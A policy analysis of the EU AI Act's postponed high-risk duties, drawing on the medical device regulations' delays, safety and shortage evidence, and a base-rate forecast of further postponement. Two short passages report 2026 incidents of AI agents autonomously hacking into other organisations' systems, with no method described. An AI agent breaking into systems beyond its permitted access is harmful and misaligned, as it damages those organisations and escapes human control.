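Such a provider also has less to lose by waiting than a device maker. It assesses its own product, so it won't lose market access for lack of a certificate, and it may doubt that an authority will check it in the first year. If L is only €100,000 and S is €200,000, the provider gains on average by waiting if the chance of delay exceeds a third. By this reasoning, many Annex III providers will still be unprepared in mid-2027.

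Companies' lack of preparation should matter less for the AI Act's date than it did for the MDR's. Legislators postponed the AI Act mainly because standards and authorities were late, which companies could not fix by working harder. In the model, if unprepared companies can raise the chance of delay by at most 30 percentage points instead of 60, there is no longer an outcome in which everyone waits, and the chance of delay settles at about 34%. But companies also have a better excuse to wait when standards are late. Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* notes that it is unclear what will happen if the standards are not finished by the new date.

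If legislators postpone the duties again, they could limit the extra time to providers that had a quality management system in place by December 2027. The standard for these systems, EN 18286, has been available since October 2026. Announcing the condition now would give companies a reason to start. It would be harder to enforce than under the MDR, because most Annex III providers have no outside certifier, whereas a notified body could confirm that a device manufacturer had applied.

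## What delay did to safety and supply

Giving companies more time to comply can keep an unsafe device on sale for years longer, but an early deadline can take away a useful device that has no replacement. The medical device record contains evidence of both harms, though most of it concerns the rules themselves and only indirectly the delays.

### The failures behind the MDR

The breast implant scandal that led to the MDR surfaced in 2010. The industrial silicone in the implants made them more likely to rupture and could cause inflammation, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*. The scandal affected hundreds of thousands of women worldwide, and regulators, including Germany's, recommended removing the implants. Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, can shed particles that damage the surrounding tissue. The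 mesh that surgeons used to support pelvic organs wore through the tissue in some women and caused lasting pain.

These failures had different causes. Poly Implant Prothèse used a material its notified body had not approved, so requiring more clinical data would probably not have stopped it, but surprise inspections and tests of finished implants might have. With the hips and meshes, the main problem was that manufacturers and surgeons knew too little about how they would perform in patients over many years.

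The MDR's reporting rules have covered legacy devices since May 2021, but the makers of those devices can put off meeting its stricter demands for clinical evidence until 2027 or 2028. Any harm from the delay would therefore probably resemble the harm from the hips and meshes more than that from the breast implants. It would come from a device made exactly as approved, with a weakness that better trials could have exposed.

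### Safety alerts in Europe and the United States

Under the old directives, the EU required less evidence about the riskiest devices than the United States did. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) explains that a company could obtain the CE marking by showing that a device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. US regulators were supposed to require trials that measured patients' health. Comparing the two systems gives a rough idea of the harm that can result from weaker evidence.

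Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They then searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
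| Share | 27% | 14% |

In the study, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU, after adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and time. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The comparison has limits because companies choose where to launch, and they may have taken their riskier designs to the less demanding regulator. The EU group also includes 103 devices that had no US approval. The result may not hold for other kinds of devices, since about 79% of the sample were cardiovascular devices, according to *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an article on the cardiology news site TCTMD. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors seemed to wait for trial results before using a new device, which would have limited the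 number of patients at risk.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Kramer and colleagues point out that a recall happens only if someone notices a problem and a regulator acts on it, and that one recall may cover a few units or millions. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 US devices. Those that had gone through the strictest review had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared because they resembled an existing product. The likely reason is that regulators reserve the strictest review for the riskiest devices, not that the review makes devices more dangerous.

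Strict review also misses many faults. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes 193 high-risk devices that passed such a review in the US between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025 there had been 68 recalls, or about 35 for every 100 devices. Even if the MDR had applied to every device on time, some unsafe ones would have reached patients.

The gap between the EU and the US probably overstates the harm from the longer transition periods, because it concerns new devices. One US study in the review by Kramer and colleagues found that companies recalled 1.3% to 1.5% of devices a year in the first four years after clearance, and 1.0% a year after that. Every device still sold under the old directives entered the market before the MDR applied in May 2021, so by May 2025 all of them had been on the market for at least four years. An implant can take a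 decade to fail, but doctors have had time to find many of the faults in these older devices. The postponement from May 2020 to May 2021 may have been riskier for each device it affected, because it gave manufacturers another year to launch new products under the old rules.

### Incident reports under the new rules

In its December 2025 evaluation, the European Commission found no major safety crisis since the MDR and IVDR were introduced. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because safety problems can go unnoticed for years. Poly Implant Prothèse used the wrong silicone for several years before the scandal broke. At an assumed average of three scandals of this size every 20 years, or 0.15 a year, the chance of seeing none in the 4.6 years between May 2021 and December 2025 would be e^(−0.15 × 4.6), or about 50%, even if the new rules changed nothing.

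Reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024. Reports of corrective actions, such as recalls, rose by only about 1%, so there were roughly 16% fewer corrective actions reported per serious incident. If devices had become more dangerous, manufacturers should have had to correct more of them. Better reporting therefore explains the figures more easily than growing danger does, but this isn't certain, since a manufacturer can also fail to act on a real problem.

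The European Commission says that it cannot tell changes in safety from changes in reporting while legacy devices dominate the market. Only 26 of 170 manufacturers said they were submitting more serious incident reports than under the directives. A few large manufacturers may account for most of the increase in reports, or companies and authorities may count reports differently.

Authorities also checked more than eight times as many product samples as before the new rules, although the number of on-site inspections did not change. More checks uncover more problems, so the count of known problems can rise even as devices become safer.

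### How to isolate the effect of delay

No published study appears to separate the effect of the delays from everything else that happened to medical devices after 2017. To do that, a researcher would need to know how many devices of each kind are in use and how often they fail. The EU had no consolidated statistics on device safety before the MDR, and it still has no complete count of the devices on sale, because EUDAMED is unfinished and legacy devices do not need the new unique identifier.

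Clinical data are also hard to obtain. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body's side refused to share such data because they were commercially sensitive. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) could not see the evidence behind 27 European approvals, so in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* they used Austrian assessments for public funding instead.

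Deaths are too rare to show whether delay affected safety. Germany's device regulator recorded 184 product-related deaths between 2005 and 2015, or about 17 a year. A 10% increase from delay would add fewer than two deaths a year, while chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about four (the square root of 17). Under-reporting would make the effect even harder to detect.

A better approach is to use the staggered deadlines. During 2028, manufacturers can still sell many lower-risk devices under the old rules, but no class III devices. Researchers could compare how incident rates change in each group. If reports per 10,000 devices fell by 20% for class III between 2027 and 2028 and by 5% for class IIa, the 15-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of ending the transition. Comparing changes avoids the problem in the US recall data, where the riskiest devices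 have the most recalls whatever the rules.

This design would still not cleanly separate devices certified under the old rules from those certified under the new ones. Many class III devices will have new certificates well before the deadline, and old implants will remain in patients for years after it. Researchers would need to sort incidents by the date of implantation and by the certificate the device had on that date.

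The expiry dates of old certificates allow a sharper test of the delay's effect on supply. The March 2023 extension revived expired certificates only under extra conditions, and a certificate's expiry date depended largely on when the notified body issued it. Products whose certificates expired in February 2023 should therefore resemble those whose certificates would have expired in April. If many more products in the February group left the market, the extension probably kept the April group on sale.

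### Shortages and lost devices

The 2023 extension almost certainly prevented shortages, because notified bodies had replaced at most a third of the old certificates by May 2024. Without the extension, manufacturers would have had to stop selling a large share of their devices. Hospitals can easily replace some of these products, and nobody knows how many were essential to patients.

Some devices disappeared or ran short anyway. The table combines figures from the evaluation with one from MedTech Europe's position paper.

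| Evidence | Who supplied it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 60% of healthcare professionals faced shortages in the past three years | Healthcare professionals | Includes shortages with other causes |
| 61% of hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals | Pharmacists, in a position paper | The same |
| Half of clinicians had problems obtaining devices after the MDR began | A medical association's survey of January 2023, cited by MedTech Europe | Timing does not prove cause |
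| 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29% planned to move none | Manufacturers, in a MedTech Europe survey of 2024 | Plans, from companies seeking lighter rules |
| National authorities granted 750 exemptions under the MDR and 49 under the IVDR | The Commission's internal data | Several can cover the same device |
| Manufacturers sent about 40 supply warnings, a third of them for devices with no alternative | Manufacturers, under a legal duty | Only covers 2025 |

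When patients or public health need a device that has not completed its assessment, an exemption lets the company sell it. Each country decides on its own exemptions, and the EU has used its procedure for a joint exemption only once. The large number of national exemptions shows that the normal route often failed to deliver a device in time, but not how many devices were involved.

The supply warnings are stronger evidence than the surveys because the law requires them. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give advance notice if an interruption or withdrawal could put patients or public health at risk. About 13 warnings have concerned devices without alternatives, which falls far short of the widespread crisis some surveys suggest. But a company that dropped a product in 2022 never had to send a warning, and some companies may not know about the duty or may underestimate the risk.

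The European Commission concludes that it cannot yet credibly estimate how far the new rules alone affected availability. Supply chain problems and changes in demand also contributed. Manufacturers said they withdrew products because of low sales and low profits, but also because some had reached the end of their life cycle, which would have happened under any rules. In the public consultation, 15 of 16 citizens reported no availability problems, but the sample is tiny and patients rarely find out when their surgeon could not get a device.

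### Rare diseases, children and hospital tests

The evidence that devices were lost is most convincing for small groups of patients. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* gives the official definition of an orphan device as one for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, where either the alternatives are inadequate or the device is clinically more effective.

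Certification costs are hard to recover on devices that sell in small numbers. If certification costs €200,000, a company that sells 100,000 units can recover the cost by adding €2 to the price of each, while a company that sells 200 units has to add €1,000. *Medical device development and innovation for rare and pediatric populations* notes that the MDR, unlike the rules in the United States and Japan, has no incentives to offset this cost.

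The board of EuDial, a European dialysis group, reports in *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice* that niche devices have disappeared under the regulation and that shortages are critical in the care of children with kidney disease. This is expert opinion rather than a count of lost devices or shortages, but these doctors use the devices and have less to gain from lighter rules than manufacturers do.

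A delay helps these patients only for a time, because certification will cost just as much in 2028. More time helps if a product is waiting in a queue for a notified body, but a product that can never earn back its certification costs needs cheaper certification, lower evidence requirements or a subsidy. Guidance from 2024 lowers the evidence requirements for orphan devices, which can go on sale with limited clinical data if the manufacturer has evaluated everything available, identified the gaps and can still show that the benefits justify the risks. The EU has also funded support for orphan devices, and its medicines agency runs a pilot programme to advise their developers.

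Hospitals that make their own tests face a similar problem. At one Belgian university hospital, about half of the diagnostic tests were in-house, and 70% of those had no commercial alternative. Participants in one consultation estimated that hospitals would give up 75% of their in-house tests because of the regulatory burden. That forecast is probably too high, since lawmakers have twice postponed the duty to look for an alternative and may now delete it. But given the Belgian hospital's figures, a deadline that removed these tests would still have been dangerous, especially in an outbreak, when laboratories may need a new test before any company sells one.

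The 2023 extension probably did more good than harm. Without it, the EU would almost certainly have lost many devices in May 2024. The added danger from old devices was probably modest, because doctors had years of experience with them and any device posing an unacceptable risk lost the extension. The case for the extension is weaker for devices whose good substitutes already had MDR certificates. Lawmakers could have ended the transition earlier for those devices, but the EU had no database to identify them.

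### AI systems already on the market

Most reasons to think the device delays did little damage do not apply to AI. Under the old directives, a notified body had to check a pacemaker before a company could sell it. Manufacturers of many lower-risk products only had to declare compliance themselves, but they still had to meet safety requirements and report serious incidents. For most Annex III uses, there was no earlier EU product law, so a company could sell software that ranks job applicants without first testing it for accuracy or bias.

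The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union confirmed the exemption for existing AI systems in the Omnibus. This exemption is also more generous than the one for legacy devices, although the AI Act's prohibitions still apply to existing systems.

| | Legacy medical devices | Existing high-risk AI systems in Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | A notified body for higher-risk products, otherwise the manufacturer | None specific to AI |
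| Duty to report serious incidents | Yes | Not under the AI Act |
| Condition for staying on sale | No unacceptable risk, and an application for a new certificate where needed | Lawful sale before the new date |
| End of the exemption | December 2027 or 2028 | None, except for systems meant for public authorities |
| Effect of a major design change | Exemption ends | The same |

The last row is hard to apply to software that its provider updates every few weeks. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not clarify which changes count. The Act does define a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the rule on existing systems refers to "significant changes in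 their designs", and a system that predates the duties may never have had a conformity assessment to compare a change with.

Suppose a provider launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and retrains it every three months on new applications. It is unclear whether retraining changes the design. If authorities decide that it does, most modern systems will soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, the tool could behave quite differently after a few years and still be exempt. The rule may also discourage repairs, because a provider that finds a serious bias can keep its exemption by making only a small fix.

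The exemption makes the effect of the delay last much longer than 16 months. As an invented example, suppose providers launch ten Annex III systems a month for private customers, and each stays in use for three years without a major redesign. During the delay, 160 such systems enter the market. If all of them had to comply in December 2027, each would have operated outside the rules for eight months on average, or 1,280 months in total. With the exemption, each can do so for 36 months, or 5,760 in total, 4.5 times as long. The delay therefore matters most for systems launched while it lasts. The MDR's transition extensions, by contrast, kept old products on sale without letting new ones in under the old rules.

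### Harm during the AI delay

There appears to be no systematic evidence yet on how much harm high-risk AI systems have caused since August 2026, partly because of the delay. Under the Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health or property, and a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a recruitment tool could qualify. The duty to report these incidents covers high-risk systems, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, authorities are unlikely to receive regular reports.

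Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents that providers create or keep under the AI Act, but providers do not yet have to produce most of the relevant ones. A rejected applicant who suspects bias, or an equality body investigating the case, therefore has less evidence. The Omnibus allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias before the duties begin, but the high-risk rules do not yet require them to test for it.

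Without incident data, the debate rests on arguments about what the rules would have achieved. Civil society groups argue that people go without protection for longer, and that the exemption can make this permanent. Some evidence suggests compliance would have helped, since the emotion recognition software that Autischer and colleagues assessed improved as a result. But that is only one system, and its assessors had no product to sell, whereas a provider checking its own recruitment software has a reason to be less thorough.

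Critics of the AI Act's high-risk rules see more danger in applying them than in delaying them. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. MedTech Europe warns that patients "will pay the highest price" when innovations available elsewhere do not reach Europe. A late launch can harm patients if, for example, the product is software that detects strokes earlier than doctors do. But the association also wants a fixed timetable for adding the Act's requirements to device law, so the industry is not arguing for leaving the matter open indefinitely.

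The argument for delay is stronger for medical AI than for most Annex III systems. A notified body already checks most medical AI under the MDR or the old directives, which limits the danger of delay, and patients can die if a useful diagnostic tool arrives late. Recruitment or credit software often has no such check, and a late launch mainly costs the provider and its customers money.

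## Estimating whether the 2027 and 2028 dates will hold

The December 2027 date will probably hold, and the August 2028 date has closer to an even chance. The estimated chance of another postponement is roughly 20–45% for the first date and 30–60% for the second, based on the record of other laws and adjusted for present conditions. Several steps depend on judgement, but a reader who disagrees with an input can replace it and recalculate.

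### What would count as a moved date

A forecaster should decide in advance what would make the forecast right or wrong. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, legislators postponed the duties in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act in July 2026. These sections define high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the duties of companies that provide or use them. The rules below refer only to those sections.

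| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Postponed | By the deadline, the EU publishes an act that delays these sections for a whole Annex III heading, such as employment, or for all AI under one of the Section A product laws |
| On time without support | The date holds, but fewer than eight of the ten areas have a cited standard or common specifications on that day |
| Narrowed | By the deadline, the EU publishes an act that permanently removes a heading, a product law or one of the main duties |
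| Not enforced | The date holds, but no authority announces a fine or an order under these sections in the first twelve months |

Some of these outcomes can occur together, as when legislators postponed and narrowed the due diligence directive. Moving medical devices to Section B, as legislators did with machinery, would count only as narrowing, even if the AI requirements in device law then took effect after August 2028. A promise of leniency like South Korea's would count as non-enforcement.

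Naming the sections matters because other duties have their own dates. Companies must also register high-risk systems in an EU database. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, registration appears to have been delayed to the second half of 2027, although legislators never changed the date of the separate article that requires it. Under the rules above, that delay does not count as a postponement.

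### From small counts to a probability

Among the laws that the EU had already postponed once, it moved two of seven application dates again. Using 2 ÷ 7 directly as the forecast would put too much trust in seven cases. The beta-binomial method treats the true rate of postponement as unknown and starts with a prior, a belief about that rate before looking at the cases. Two numbers describe the prior. They work like imaginary past laws, *a* that moved and *b* that held. If *k* of *n* real laws moved, then

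chance that the next date moves = (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule is the version with a = b = 1. The table compares it with a prior under which postponements are rare (a = 1, b = 4) and one under which they are common (a = 4, b = 1).

| Class | Moved | Few expected | Even | Many expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that need certifiers or new standards, broadest count | 5 of 10 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
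| Laws already postponed once | 4 of 8 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| The same, application dates only | 2 of 7 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| The same, only if the second date has moved or arrived | 4 of 5 | 50% | 71% | 80% |

Changing the prior moves each estimate by 20 to 30 percentage points, so these counts are too small to give a firm estimate. With the even prior, the 80% interval for the true rate behind the 2 of 7 still runs from 15% to 54%.

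The third row is the closest match because both AI Act deadlines are application dates. But it counts the two medical device laws as successes, even though legislators could extend those laws' transition periods instead of moving their application dates, an option the AI Act mostly lacks. The figure in the last row is too high because it includes a law whose second date is still to come only if that date has already moved.

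A starting figure of 40% is a reasonable compromise between the 33% for application dates and the 50% for the two broader classes. A range of 25% to 60% covers nine of the twelve figures in the table.

### Adjusting for conditions in December 2026

The next step is easier with odds, the chance of postponement divided by the chance of no postponement. A 40% chance gives odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a factor for each condition that makes the AI Act different from a typical law in these classes. A factor above 1 makes postponement more likely. Late standards and certifiers already affected many laws in the classes, so the factors should reflect only how much better or worse the AI Act's position is than that of a typical law.

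| Condition | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Most standards are missing | × 1.4 | × 1.2 |
| Dependence on certifiers | × 0.6 | × 1.3 |
| More simplification of digital law is planned | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Medical devices may leave the direct duties | – | × 0.7 |
| Concern after the AI incidents of 2026 | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
| Official preparation and little open debate about delay | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
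| Resulting odds | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| **Chance of postponement** | **32%** | **43%** |

**Standards.** All but one of the AI standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The AI Act is therefore in a worse position than the radio equipment rules were before their second date. This factor matters less for August 2028 because the standards bodies have eight more months.

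The **certifier** factor differs most between the two dates. A shortage of certifiers would block few sales in December 2027, because most providers facing that date can assess their own systems, but it could hold up many medical devices with AI in August 2028. The August factor is only 1.3 because existing notified bodies may be allowed to assess the AI in the meantime.

In its *Commission work programme 2027*, published in November 2026, the European Commission plans to look for further ways to simplify digital rules. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, intends a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, according to the Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes the 2025 proposals as the first step of a wider review due to finish by 2027.

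Another postponement would also fit the Commission's timetable. *European Commission Work Programme 2027* (Deb and McManus, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, lists a "Digital Transformation, Simplification and Copyright package" for the first quarter of 2027, though it is not clear whether the package will include the AI Act. The Commission also plans to propose delaying some duties under the Methane Regulation, so it still uses postponement as a remedy. But it has less room for new proposals. It plans 23 new initiatives in 2027, down from 38 in 2026, and Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) reports that it will give priority to laws already under negotiation.

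**Medical devices.** If the MDR revision moves medical devices to Section B, their makers will have much less reason to ask for more time. The revision could still fail or come late, so the factor is 0.7 rather than lower.

The AI safety incidents of 2026 have drawn the Commission's attention. Its work programme mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, and that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have called for full enforcement in a letter. But the letter concerns the most powerful general-purpose models, whose rules already apply, and a politician can want strict control of those models and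 still support a delay for recruitment software. The incidents therefore get a modest factor, weaker for 2028 because public attention may fade.

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it would support a second delay. Its AI Office has drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of Annex III systems must carry out from 2 December 2027, and is taking comments until 15 January. This is weak evidence that the date will hold, because officials would probably do this work even if they expected a delay.

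The lack of open debate is slightly better evidence. *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described companies as stuck in "regulatory limbo" while they waited for a decision on delay. It was published on 6 August 2025, as far from the first deadline as 6 December 2026 is from the new one. No comparable public campaign for a second delay is visible yet, although industry may be waiting for the new package.

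The two forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. Legislators moved both dates in one law last time, and would probably do so again. Suppose that a postponement of the December date has a 75% chance of bringing the August date with it. The 43% for August then implies a 28% chance of postponement if the December date holds:

0.32 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.28 ≈ 0.43

### Which assumptions matter most

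The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range tried | December 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting base rate | 25% to 60% | 19–51% | 28–63% |
| Late standards | × 1.0 to × 2.0 | 25–40% | 39–56% |
| Certifiers | × 0.4 to × 0.9 for December, × 1.0 to × 2.0 for August | 24–41% | 37–54% |
| Simplification | × 1.0 to × 1.8 | 26–39% | 37–51% |
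| AI incidents | × 0.6 to × 1.0 | 26–37% | 34–46% |
| Medical devices leaving | × 0.5 to × 1.0 | – | 35–52% |

The base rate affects the forecast most, so the choice of past cases matters more than any current news. The ranges of 20–45% and 30–60% are slightly narrower than those in the first row because the extreme base rates are less plausible than the middle ones. Although wide, the ranges still rule out treating either date as certain to hold or certain to move.

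If legislators move a date, the most likely delay is one year. Of the six amendments that postponed dates in the eleven comparison laws, five added one year and one added two. The most likely new dates would be December 2028 and August 2029. A two-year delay is more plausible if legislators decide to rewrite the duties first, as they did with sustainability reporting.

The other outcomes are harder to estimate because there is less past evidence on them.

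| Outcome | December 2027 | August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed | 20–45% | 30–60% |
| Without support, if the date holds | 65–85% | 35–65% |
| Narrowed | 15–35% | 35–60% |
| Not enforced in the first year, if the date holds | 50–80% | 50–80% |

The estimated 75% chance that most support will be missing in December 2027 is based on the pace of the first AI standard. At that pace, a draft that entered its public enquiry now would be cited only two weeks before the deadline. Multiplying the 75% by the 68% chance that the date holds gives a 51% chance that the date holds with most support missing, which is the most likely outcome for the December date.

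The rules due in August 2028 are more likely to be narrowed than those due in 2027, because the MDR revision already includes that change. The enforcement figures are the least certain. In July 2026 several countries had yet to appoint the authorities they need, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and a new authority may well spend its first year giving advice.

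### Counting back from the deadlines

A postponement has to become law before the old date arrives, so the estimated probability of a delay should fall as time passes without a proposal. The AI Omnibus took 247 days from proposal to publication. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a delay by 30 March 2027 to move the December 2027 date, and by 29 November 2027 to move the August 2028 date.

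Legislators can work much faster, however. To work out how much the chance should fall, a forecaster needs to know how late past proposals came. The table uses five delays to laws that depend on certifiers or standards. The proposals came 256 days before the deadline for the AI Omnibus, 224 for the first IVDR extension, 183 for the MDR corrigendum, 89 for the battery rules and 53 for the MDR's pandemic delay. If *p* is the chance of postponement now and *s* is the share of past proposals that had still not appeared at the same distance from the deadline, then

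updated chance = p × s ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

For example, only one of the five proposals would have appeared by 30 March 2027, so *s* is 0.8 and the chance falls from 32% to 27%.

| Pace of the law | Days needed | Last day to propose, first date | Chance if nothing by then | Last day to propose, second date | Chance if nothing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Omnibus | 247 | 30 March 2027 | 27% | 29 November 2027 | 38% |
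| Second IVDR extension | 168 | 17 June 2027 | 16% | 16 February 2028 | 23% |
| First IVDR extension | 106 | 18 August 2027 | 16% | 18 April 2028 | 23% |
| MDR extension of 2023 | 73 | 20 September 2027 | 9% | 21 May 2028 | 13% |
| MDR pandemic delay | 21 | 11 November 2027 | Near zero | 12 July 2028 | Near zero |

The end of March is therefore a weak test of whether the dates will hold. A company that assumed every delay takes as long as the Omnibus would rule out a delay on 31 March, when the chance of one is still about one in four. Mid-June is more informative, because three of the five past proposals had appeared by the same distance from their deadlines. With only five cases, though, one more early or late proposal would change these figures by several percentage points.

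The form of the next proposal matters as much as its date, because broad packages take longer than amendments that only move dates. MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* appears to concern the data and privacy proposal that the Commission presented with the AI Omnibus. If so, that proposal will have taken about 15 months to reach a vote. New AI Act dates in a similar package would probably arrive too late for December 2027, unless legislators split them off and passed them first, as they did with the "stop-the-clock" directive for sustainability rules.

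Suppose half of the 32% depends on a broad package that needs at least 247 days, and the other half on a short amendment that could come at any time. If the Commission has proposed nothing by 30 March, the first half disappears and the chance falls to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.68), or 19%, instead of 27%.

Legislators could also change the dates without a new proposal, by adding the change to a law they are already negotiating, such as the companion package or the MDR revision. Tracking the forecast therefore requires following amendments to those laws as well as the Commission's announcements. The August column needs a further correction if legislators have already moved the December date but not the August one. Silence about August is then weaker evidence, because they recently considered that date and left it alone.

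A formal proposal for another delay would change the forecast far more than the absence of one. Legislators passed every extension that the Commission proposed for the medical device laws, and they passed the Omnibus despite a dispute that nearly ended the talks. A proposal made early enough would justify raising the chance of another delay to about 90%.

### How earlier forecasts did

There seems to be no public prediction market or forecasting question on the new high-risk dates. The nearest equivalent is *Passing of the AI Act* (Schoenegger, 2021), which asked when the EU would pass the law. It was posted on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and later see how accurate they were. The page gives a community forecast of 30 May 2024, nine days after the law passed on 21 May. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as an event approaches, which makes this accuracy less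 impressive. Predicting when a law will pass is also different from predicting whether its duties will start on time.

Informal predictions about the August 2026 deadline did worse. In July 2025 the Commission promised "no stop the clock, no grace period, no pause", as quoted in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, but that assurance held for less than five months.

The other clear mistake came much later. After negotiators failed to agree on 28 April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *94 Days, No Extension, 12 Models in Scope* described the August deadline to compliance teams as "locked in". Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* confirms that the talks had almost broken down, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Tech Jacks Solutions treated one failed meeting as the end of the process, although both sides still had a strong reason to settle. Bertuzzi did better by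 treating the decision as open.

Such predictions can be compared by their Brier scores. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the date moved and 0 if it held, and lower is better. If "locked in" means a 5% chance of delay, the score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90. Someone who knew only that four of the nine other laws in the broadest certifier class had moved would have said 45%, using the even prior, and scored 0.30. A 50% forecast scores 0.25. The base rate was therefore no better than a 50% forecast here, but using it would have avoided the much larger error of the 5% forecast.

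These examples are not a fair sample, since people are more likely to remember confident predictions that failed. They do suggest that official denials and collapsed talks deserve little weight. The 32% forecast that the December 2027 date will move will score 0.10 if the date holds and 0.46 if it moves. It would take scores from many similar forecasts to show whether 32% was a good estimate.

### The case that the dates will hold, and the case that they will not

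One argument that the dates will hold is that legislators have easier ways to deal with poor preparation than another delay, which would mean admitting that they got the date wrong twice. They can let the duties begin while standards are still missing, as they did for medical devices in 2021, leave national authorities to be lenient at first, or extend the temporary powers of existing notified bodies.

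A second delay would also be harder to defend than the first. In 2026 legislators could say that the original timetable had been too optimistic. Moving the dates again would penalise companies that had trusted the new ones. It would also come soon after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Since existing systems are exempt, a delay would not be needed to protect products that people already rely on.

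The dates could slip again because most causes of the first delay remain. Standards and national authorities are still late, and Parliament, which accepted this as a reason for delay in 2026, could accept it again in 2027.

Pressure for lighter rules also remains steady. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) found in July 2026, just after legislators approved the Omnibus, that industry still considered the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, from the employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, welcomes the Commission's plan to simplify more digital rules in 2027. If the new digital package reopens the AI Act, companies will have an obvious opportunity to ask for more time.

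For December 2027 the first case is stronger, because a recruitment software company can sell its product whether or not the standards are ready. The state of the standards in mid-2027 would be the best reason to change that view. If most of the ten areas have a cited standard by then, the factor for late standards should fall from 1.4 to about 0.7, which lowers the chance of postponement to 19%. If hardly any more have been cited, a factor of 2.0 would raise the chance to 40%. Either figure should be lowered if nobody has proposed a delay by then.

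For August 2028, the two cases are about equally strong, and the MDR revision matters more than the standards. The chance that the date holds is about 30% if medical devices move to Section B, using a factor of 0.4 instead of 0.7, and about 52% if they stay in Section A, where the factor no longer applies. The full Parliament's vote in December 2026 will be the first indication of which outcome is more likely, although the Council still has to agree.
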